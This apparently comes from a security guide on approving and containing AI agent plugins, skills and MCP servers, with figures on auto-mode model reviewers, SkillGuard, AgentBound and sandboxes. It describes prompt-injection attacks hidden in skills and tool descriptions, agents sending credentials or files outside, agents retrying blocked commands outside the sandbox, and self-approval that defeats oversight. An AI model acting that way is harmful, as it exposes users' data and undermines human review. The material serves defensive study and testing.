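Claude Code already protects part of this list. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file can't switch a session into the mode that skips all prompts or the mode that leaves them to an automated reviewer. If the file specifies the first mode, the session starts with manual approval instead. This prevents a shared repository from loosening the user's permissions this way. The user's own settings can still enable either mode, so the agent shouldn't be able to edit them.

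*Ring-0 by Default* finds that skills and MCP servers still lack four of seven packaging safeguards. In an operating system, such safeguards include checking signatures, identifying publishers and recording versions. A company that wants each approval to identify the exact content approved may have to keep its own catalogue and hashes, as the company in the example does.

### The case for a separate model

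A serious objection to relying on human approval is that a separate model may review more carefully, because tired people approve almost anything and a model never gets tired. The best-documented attempt at this is Anthropic's auto mode, which sends an agent's riskier actions to a second model that allows or blocks them in place of the user. Auto mode became the default for individual and Team plans in August 2026, and newer versions of Claude Code start in it on every plan.

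Anthropic's main evidence comes from 1,053 paid testers, who each saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of them. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed. Combining the testers' refusals with auto mode would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

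Those are bad results for human review, even allowing for the source. Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product. The testers worked in a set-up built for the experiment, with none of their own files at risk, and might have been more careful on their own computers. But this is unlikely to explain a gap of 75 points.

It is less clear how far the result applies to installation. Anthropic also reports that users refuse only 3 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans. Approving a plugin is more like approving a plan than approving one in a long series of commands, since it happens less often and concerns a whole piece of work. But people may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, and participants in the mock marketplace of MCP servers chose no better than chance.

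Automated reviewers make plenty of mistakes too, and the rate depends heavily on the test.

| Test of auto mode | Result | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions at Anthropic, March 2026 | Missed 17% | Only 52 actions |
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, March | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions | Anthropic's own work only |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks, April | Missed 81% of unsafe actions | Built to be difficult, and before later improvements |
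| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, reported in August | Missed 12%, then 7% after changes | Anthropic had seen some of the attacks when it made the changes |
| Harm hidden in a tool, October | 62.7% of tasks ended in harm | Run with other companies' models |

The April result comes from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave the agent 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not, and examined the 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 36.8 per cent were not reviewed, because auto mode let the agent edit files inside the project freely, which is a good reason to keep approval records outside the project folder. Among the 160 actions it checked, the reviewer missed 70.3 per cent of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the safe ones. The researchers attribute the gap between their figure and Anthropic's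 17 per cent to the different kind of task.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to tidy up a piece of work, for example, doesn't cover overwriting its history. A reviewer could make the same mistake at installation by treating "sort out these invoices" as consent to install a plugin, or approval of one email tool as consent to another.

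Relying on the user's wishes causes a different problem when the user asks for the wrong thing. *Ajar* (2026) found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction came in the user's own input. If the accountant tells her agent to install a plugin, the request will pass a reviewer that checks only whether she asked for it. An install review must also determine whether she should have the plugin, given what else is on her machine. Since August, Anthropic has described some actions, such as sending secrets outside, as ones the reviewer should never approve, and organisations can add their own.

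The October test, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, shows that a model reviewer needs to see what a command does to judge it well. Auto mode's reviewer sees the command but not what the code behind it does. When the researchers replaced it with one that saw the effects of running the command in an isolated copy of the workspace, harm fell from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent. Being stricter was no substitute for this evidence, because in the researchers' own system a reviewer without it blocked 61.8 per cent of harmless commands that looked identical to the dangerous ones. With the evidence, the same reviewer blocked 1.0 per cent.

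Their reviewer examined only one run of each command, but a plugin reviewer could use the same approach. Given the files and sandbox results for invoice-match, a model can find the storage token and the exchange-rate host, which it could only guess at from the manifest.

The objection is therefore right about routine prompts, and probably about many installations by people who can't read code. But it does not support self-approval, because every good result for automated review comes from a model other than the agent requesting the action.

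### Self-approval, model review and standing policy

People sometimes call all three of these arrangements "automatic approval", but they differ in who makes the decision.

| | Self-approval | Review by an independent model | Policy that a person sets in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The agent that wants the component | A model that the agent cannot instruct or configure | The person who wrote the policy |
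| Basis | The agent's reasoning and everything it has read | The request, the files and test results | Fixed facts, such as the source and the hash |
| Typical failure | It repeats the original mistake | It sees consent where there was none, or lacks evidence | It admits a case that nobody foresaw |
| Reasonable use | Nothing that adds access or instructions | Refusing components, and advising a person | Low-risk installations |

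A second copy of the same model is not an independent reviewer. Anthropic points out that when one agent delegates work to another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its check when the work is handed over and again when the result comes back. An agent that could brief its own reviewer, choose the reviewer's model or edit the reviewer's rules would in effect still be approving itself. Two models from the same company may also have the same blind spots, even if neither can influence the other. If thousands of users rely on one reviewer, a component it wrongly approves is approved for all of them.

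A standing policy lets a person decide what an agent may install before the agent has a reason to install anything. For example, a company could let an agent enable any skill that contains only text, comes from the company's own catalogue and has the same hash as a copy that somebody has read. The agent starts the installation, but a person has already approved it. The agent must not be able to edit the policy or add anything to the catalogue.

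Such a policy works best when software can check its conditions exactly, and is weaker when a model has to decide which components count as low-risk. Yan tested a model that sorted tools into categories, such as sending or deleting, from their names, descriptions and inputs. When the simulated user had banned a category, the model failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools in that category. Sending the doubtful cases to the user reduced that to 11 per cent. When asked repeatedly what ten difficult tools did, the model gave inconsistent answers for five of them. None of the descriptions in the test was deliberately misleading, as a malicious developer's might be. A policy based on the developer's declared permissions has the same weakness.

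The company could let the agent reinstall the approved copy of invoice-match 1.2.0 on the accountant's new laptop without asking anyone, if the laptop has the same sandbox. Version 1.3.0 would first go to an independent model, which could reject it or pass its findings to the reviewer.

Someone who installs plugins at home has no administrator or colleague to ask. An independent model that has read the files will often assess a plugin better than she can, and she would be sensible to reject any plugin it rejects. If it finds nothing wrong, she should still approve the installation herself, because the model may have no information about the tax records in the next folder.

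## Limits after approval and tests of the gate

The company in the example keeps invoice-match in a sandbox because Claude Code doesn't hold a plugin to its declared permissions. A platform could enforce those permissions itself, as Android does, by denying any permission the manifest leaves out. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* compares the underlying problem to one that package managers and operating systems have always had, which is whether to believe what software claims about itself. Enforcement wouldn't stop a plugin from under-declaring its permissions, but it would limit the damage.

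### Enforcing the manifest

When an agent loads a skill, *SkillGuard* adds the permissions in the skill's manifest to a list for the session. Each time the agent picks a tool, a hook pauses the call, works out which permission the call needs and checks the list. If the permission is missing, or the call breaks a condition such as "workspace only", SkillGuard blocks it.

Shell commands need an extra step, because one command can read files, install software and contact a website. A second, read-only agent examines the command and any scripts it runs, and lists the permissions they need. If this analysis fails, the command doesn't run. In one of the paper's examples, a tampered skill for editing Word documents contains an instruction to run a "backup" script that sends the document to an outside server. The manifest doesn't list permission to send data to the web, so SkillGuard blocks the script.

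The researchers tested 50 skills on three agents. Each skill had a clean version, one with a malicious instruction disguised as a normal step, and one with an obvious malicious instruction. The table shows the results without SkillGuard, then with it. They counted completed tasks in the runs with disguised attacks.

| Agent | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
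|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 39, then 27 of 50 | 28, then 18 of 50 | 39, then 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI | 12, then 3 of 50 | 24, then 7 of 50 | 40, then 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code | 2, then 1 of 50 | 3, then 2 of 50 | 29, then 29 of 41 |
| All three | 35.3%, then 20.7% | 36.7%, then 18.0% | 87.1%, then 80.6% |

SkillGuard cut the number of successful attacks from 108 to 58. The agents also completed fewer tasks with it, and the whole drop came from Codex, probably because it tried legitimate steps that needed permissions nobody had listed. Codex's runs also took almost twice as long, since it tended to look for another route after a refusal. All three agents used small models, so the results may differ for larger ones.

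The manifests in this test were unusually good because two of the researchers wrote them from the skills before anyone had tampered with the files. The test therefore resembles an attack on a skill with an honestly written manifest. But a malicious developer writes his own manifest and can list web access in it.

The researchers automatically approved every declared request. They call their result a lower bound on the protection because a real user might refuse some of those requests. That holds only if undeclared requests stay blocked. In one description of the design, SkillGuard refers undeclared requests to the user, and users approve many requests, so the actual protection could be lower than the result.

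Most of the attacks that got through used permissions the skill was supposed to have. One skill forwarded every message in the inbox to an outside address, which takes the same permissions as sending an ordinary email. Another replaced politically sensitive words in a document, which only required permission to read and write the file. The researchers suggest limiting network permissions to named domains. This would stop a skill from contacting servers outside those domains, but not from forwarding the inbox through the email service it normally uses.

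### Choosing the folder and the host

SkillGuard checks the agent's tool calls, but an MCP server can act without a tool call. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts each server in its own container, where it starts with no access. The server's manifest lists general capabilities, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user chooses the exact folders and web addresses these capabilities apply to.

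This choice provides most of the protection, because general capabilities differ little from one server to another. The team had an AI model write manifests for 296 popular servers. Outgoing network access appeared in 83.1 per cent of them and file reading in 74.1 per cent, so at least 57 per cent had both. A reviewer who approves "files and network" without naming a folder and a host has allowed the server to read any file and send it anywhere.

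A model can produce a useful first draft of a manifest. For 48 servers, the drafts agreed with human-written manifests on 787 of 816 entries. Most of the errors were omissions, which break a feature when the manifest is enforced rather than leaving a security gap. The paper's other accuracy figure, 80.9 per cent, is weaker evidence because few developers responded. The team sent drafts to the developers of 96 servers; 17 accepted them, four rejected them as inaccurate, and nearly all the rest never replied.

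In the security tests, the container stopped both a maps server that switched from Google's address to another one and a server built to steal a private key. It did not stop an injection attack on a database that the server was allowed to use. It also did not stop a time-zone server whose tool description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a different server, because no request went to a forbidden address. The containers added a few hundred milliseconds to server startup and almost no delay afterwards. They download the server's package before restricting the network, so pinning the package still matters.

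### What a sandbox covers

Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands, enforced by the operating system. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes two boundaries, one for files and one for the network. Each depends on the other, because a program with unrestricted network access can send out any file it can read, and one with unrestricted file access can change other software on the machine to get network access. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent, because users no longer have to approve each command inside it.

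This sandbox contains only part of invoice-match. The agent starts `match.py` as a shell command, so the script runs inside the sandbox. But according to Anthropic, local MCP servers, hooks and plugin monitors run outside it with the user's full access, so it wouldn't limit the mail server. Sandboxed commands can also read almost the whole computer by default, including the payroll folder. To contain the whole plugin, the company has to run Claude Code itself inside a container or virtual machine that holds only the invoices folder, which is the kind of sandbox the accountant uses.

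Anthropic documents some further defaults that a company relying on the built-in sandbox should change:

- The sandbox is off until someone turns it on. If a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it, unless `failIfUnavailable` is set to true.
- When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may try it again outside. A saved rule that allows `Bash(python3 *)` also approves that second attempt, without a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents it.

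The sandbox can also protect the token that `match.py` uses for file storage. If masking is on, the script gets only a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real token into requests to hosts the user has listed for that token. If the script sent the token to the exchange-rate service, the service would receive the placeholder. Masking depends on an experimental feature that lets the proxy decrypt traffic, and it doesn't hide the token from programs outside the sandbox, such as the mail server.

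### New network destinations

When a sandboxed program tries to reach a host that isn't on the list of allowed hosts, the platform can refuse or ask someone. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes how NemoClaw, which runs agents in a sandbox, asks an operator. NemoClaw blocks the connection and shows the operator the host, the port and the program that made the request. If the operator approves, it adds the host to the running policy.

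If the company had skipped the inspection and enforced invoice-match's original manifest, which lists the invoices folder and email, SkillGuard would probably have blocked `match.py` on its first run because of the undeclared token and host. With a network sandbox, the undeclared exchange-rate host would have caused no trouble until the first euro invoice arrived, when the accountant would have seen a request from `python3` to connect to an unfamiliar host.

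The accountant couldn't have judged it from that, but the inspector could because she had read the code. It is better to add such hosts to the list during install review. A later request for an unlisted host then means something has changed, so the sandbox should refuse it and notify the reviewer without asking the accountant.

Rules for hosts can be more specific than allowing or blocking all access. NVIDIA ties each rule to particular programs and can limit it to fetching data. Tying rules to programs helps less with scripts, since a rule for `python3` covers every Python script in the same sandbox.

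An agent can also leak data through an allowed host. InfoQ describes a flaw in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in which a malicious file made the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's account. The check allowed the upload because it went through Anthropic's own service, which was on the list of allowed hosts. Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy that accepts only the credential issued to that user's session. The company approving the plugin has the same problem with its file storage if the provider has other customers, so the storage token should be tied to the company's account in a way the sandbox can check. For email, the company has to limit recipients at the mail service, because a list of allowed hosts can't control who receives a message.

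A policy that denies by default can still allow nearly everything. NemoClaw's "Personal" setting lets any program in the sandbox reach almost any address through the two standard web ports without a prompt. Old approvals may also last longer than an operator expects. In June 2026, NVIDIA's *What's the best way to require human approval before an AI agent* stated that approvals reset when someone destroys and recreates the sandbox. According to newer NVIDIA documentation, a rebuild keeps the current policy, so anyone who rebuilds to clear old approvals should check afterwards which ones remain.

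### Should containment come before review?

Researchers at the security company CertiK showed that a malicious skill could pass ClawHub's checks and then run commands on the host machine, U.Today reports. They argue that platforms should expect some threats to get past any review and concentrate on limiting the damage.

In an Anthropic test described by InfoQ, a phishing message led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to fetch cloud credentials and send them outside. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Blocking network access would have stopped it, even though the request came from the user.

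Someone still has to choose the limits, and choosing them well requires knowing what the component does. In the AgentBound tests, a tester approved each server's exact permissions, and SkillGuard depended on two researchers reading every skill. A container also can't detect a component's purpose. The money-radar skill on ClawHub, which sent users through its publisher's referral links, needed only the access a shopping assistant would have.

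CertiK rightly advises companies to have a working sandbox before they approve their first plugin, because the sandbox also protects against faults that the reviewer misses and against later changes. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) goes further and would require every MCP server to run in a container with read-only files and a list of approved hosts. Reviewers then only have to decide whether the component should be installed at all and which folders and hosts it can access. This advice is of little use to home users who can't set up a container. CertiK's suggestion to keep such agents away from sensitive data and credentials is more useful to them.

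### Keeping track of what was approved

Bouzoukas (2026), in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, imagines a finance team that installs an extension to reconcile invoices. A week later, a supplier calls because a confidential attachment has gone to an outsider, and nobody can show which extension ran or what it sent. Bouzoukas wants marketplaces to keep records that show what ran, what access it had, what it changed and when it stopped. A company needs the same records for its own machines, and an inventory covers what access each extension had.

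| Inventory field | Entry for invoice-match |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | Company copy of 1.2.0, with its stored hash |
| Responsible people | The reviewers who approved it, and the accountant who uses it |
| Location | The accountant's laptop, in the invoices sandbox |
| Folders | Invoices |
| Hosts | Mail service, file storage, exchange-rate service |
| Credentials | A token that reads purchase orders, and the accountant's email account |
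| Expiry | Six months after approval, or when the accountant changes jobs |

Activity records have to come from outside the component, because a malicious component could omit some of its own actions. The test sandbox in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) intercepts each MCP server's web requests and logs the calls and their contents. Such a log would show whom invoice-match emailed and what it attached. It would also contain copies of the invoices, so for everyday use the company might record only the time, recipient and size of each message.

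An expiry date is useful because access tends to grow. *MCP-38* points out that servers request more permissions as they gain features but keep them when features are removed. When an approval expires, the platform should disable the component rather than just send a reminder, which people can ignore. If the hash still matches, renewal can be quick. The reviewer checks that someone still uses the plugin and that it still needs each host and token.

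Credentials should expire much sooner, so that a stolen token soon stops working even if nobody notices the theft. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) recommends using short-lived credentials and checking every tool call against a token that permits only certain actions.

Deleting a plugin's folder may not end its access. According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), many MCP servers check a user's authorisation once and then store the credentials locally. Claude Code permanently saves permission for a host if the user chooses not to be asked again, and that permission isn't tied to any one plugin. In OpenClaw, an "allow always" decision lasts only if the plugin stores it, so an administrator may have no single list of approvals to clear.

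To remove invoice-match completely, the company would:

1. Disable the plugin and confirm that the mail server's process has stopped.
2. Cancel the storage token at the service that issued it, and sign the plugin out of the email account.
3. Delete stored credentials, saved hosts and saved permission rules that nothing else needs.
4. Use the inventory to find other machines with the same copy.

If the plugin looks malicious, someone should save its files and the activity records before deleting anything. The company should also replace every credential the plugin could have read, even if there is no record that it did.

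### Testing the gate with planted faults

An organisation can't tell from its approvals how many bad components it has let through, because it doesn't know which ones are bad. Planting harmless dummy components in the review queue, suggested earlier for suspicious set-up steps, can also test whether reviewers catch other faults. A dummy could contact an undeclared host that the organisation owns, read a fake token, or start an unpinned server.

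Someone outside the review team should keep the list of planted components and withdraw each one after the decision. The components should be few and look like the rest of the queue, because a reviewer who knows that every third plugin is a test will probably read more carefully than usual.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Miss rate | Planted faulty components that reviewers approved, divided by all planted faulty components |
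| Wrongful refusals | Sound components that reviewers refused, divided by all sound components they reviewed |
| Time per decision | Working time for each component, and the time its user waited |
| Escaped changes | Planted changes that ran without a new approval, divided by all planted changes |

The first two measures should be read together, because a reviewer who refuses everything never misses a fault. To count wrongful refusals, the company has to know which components are sound. It can plant some sound components along with the faulty ones, or have a second person recheck a sample of refusals.

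To test for escaped changes, the company alters components it has already approved and checks whether each change triggers the required re-approval. It might change one character in a script, add a hook, or have a test server send a new tool description. *MalSkillBench* offers verified malicious skills for testing scanners. These skills should stay on an isolated machine and never enter the live queue.

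The limits also need testing. Anthropic suggests asking the agent to run commands that the sandbox should block, such as creating a file in the home directory. If a user types the command herself, it usually runs outside the sandbox, so this doesn't test the sandbox. The company should repeat the attempt from a dummy MCP server and a dummy hook, because the built-in sandbox covers neither.

Suppose reviewers catch all 59 planted faults in a test. If their true miss rate were 5 per cent, the probability of catching all 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 per cent. Since that is below 5 per cent, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate for such faults is under 5 per cent. A test with 58 faults would be slightly too small, because the probability would be 5.1 per cent.

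A small company may manage only 20 planted faults, and catching all of them would show that the miss rate is below about 14 per cent. If reviewers miss one fault, the company needs 93 in total to support the original claim. These figures assume that each catch is independent of the others and that the planted faults resemble the real ones. A test with 59 suspicious set-up steps, for example, would not measure how well reviewers spot a hidden backdoor.

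### A worked example of the error rates

Suppose people submit 1,000 components and 54 are harmful, about the share of skills that *Beyond Maliciousness* flagged. Suppose also that reviewers catch 80 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly refuse 10 per cent of the rest. Nobody has measured these two rates for install review.

The reviewers refuse about 43 harmful components and approve about 11. Of the 946 sound ones, they refuse about 95 and approve 851. Of the 862 components they approve in total, 1.25 per cent are harmful. More than two-thirds of their refusals are mistakes, which would make them unpopular even though they are doing fairly well.

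For a user with ten approved components, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.9875¹⁰, or about 12 per cent. Without review, it would be 43 per cent.

In the next table, only the share of harmful components that reviewers catch changes. The first row uses 29 per cent, the share that participants found in Song and colleagues' mock marketplace.

| Harmful components caught | Harmful components approved | Harmful share of approvals | Chance of at least one in ten |
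|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 38 | 4.3% | 36% |
| 50% | 27 | 3.1% | 27% |
| 80% | 11 | 1.3% | 12% |
| 95% | 3 | 0.3% | 3% |

The calculation treats the user's ten components as independent random picks from everything the reviewers approved. But someone who installs one plugin from a bad publisher may well install another. Harmful components would then be concentrated among fewer users. The chance of having at least one would be lower than 12 per cent, but users who had one would be more likely to have several. If 50 accountants at a company all use the same ten approved plugins, either all of them have a harmful one or none do.
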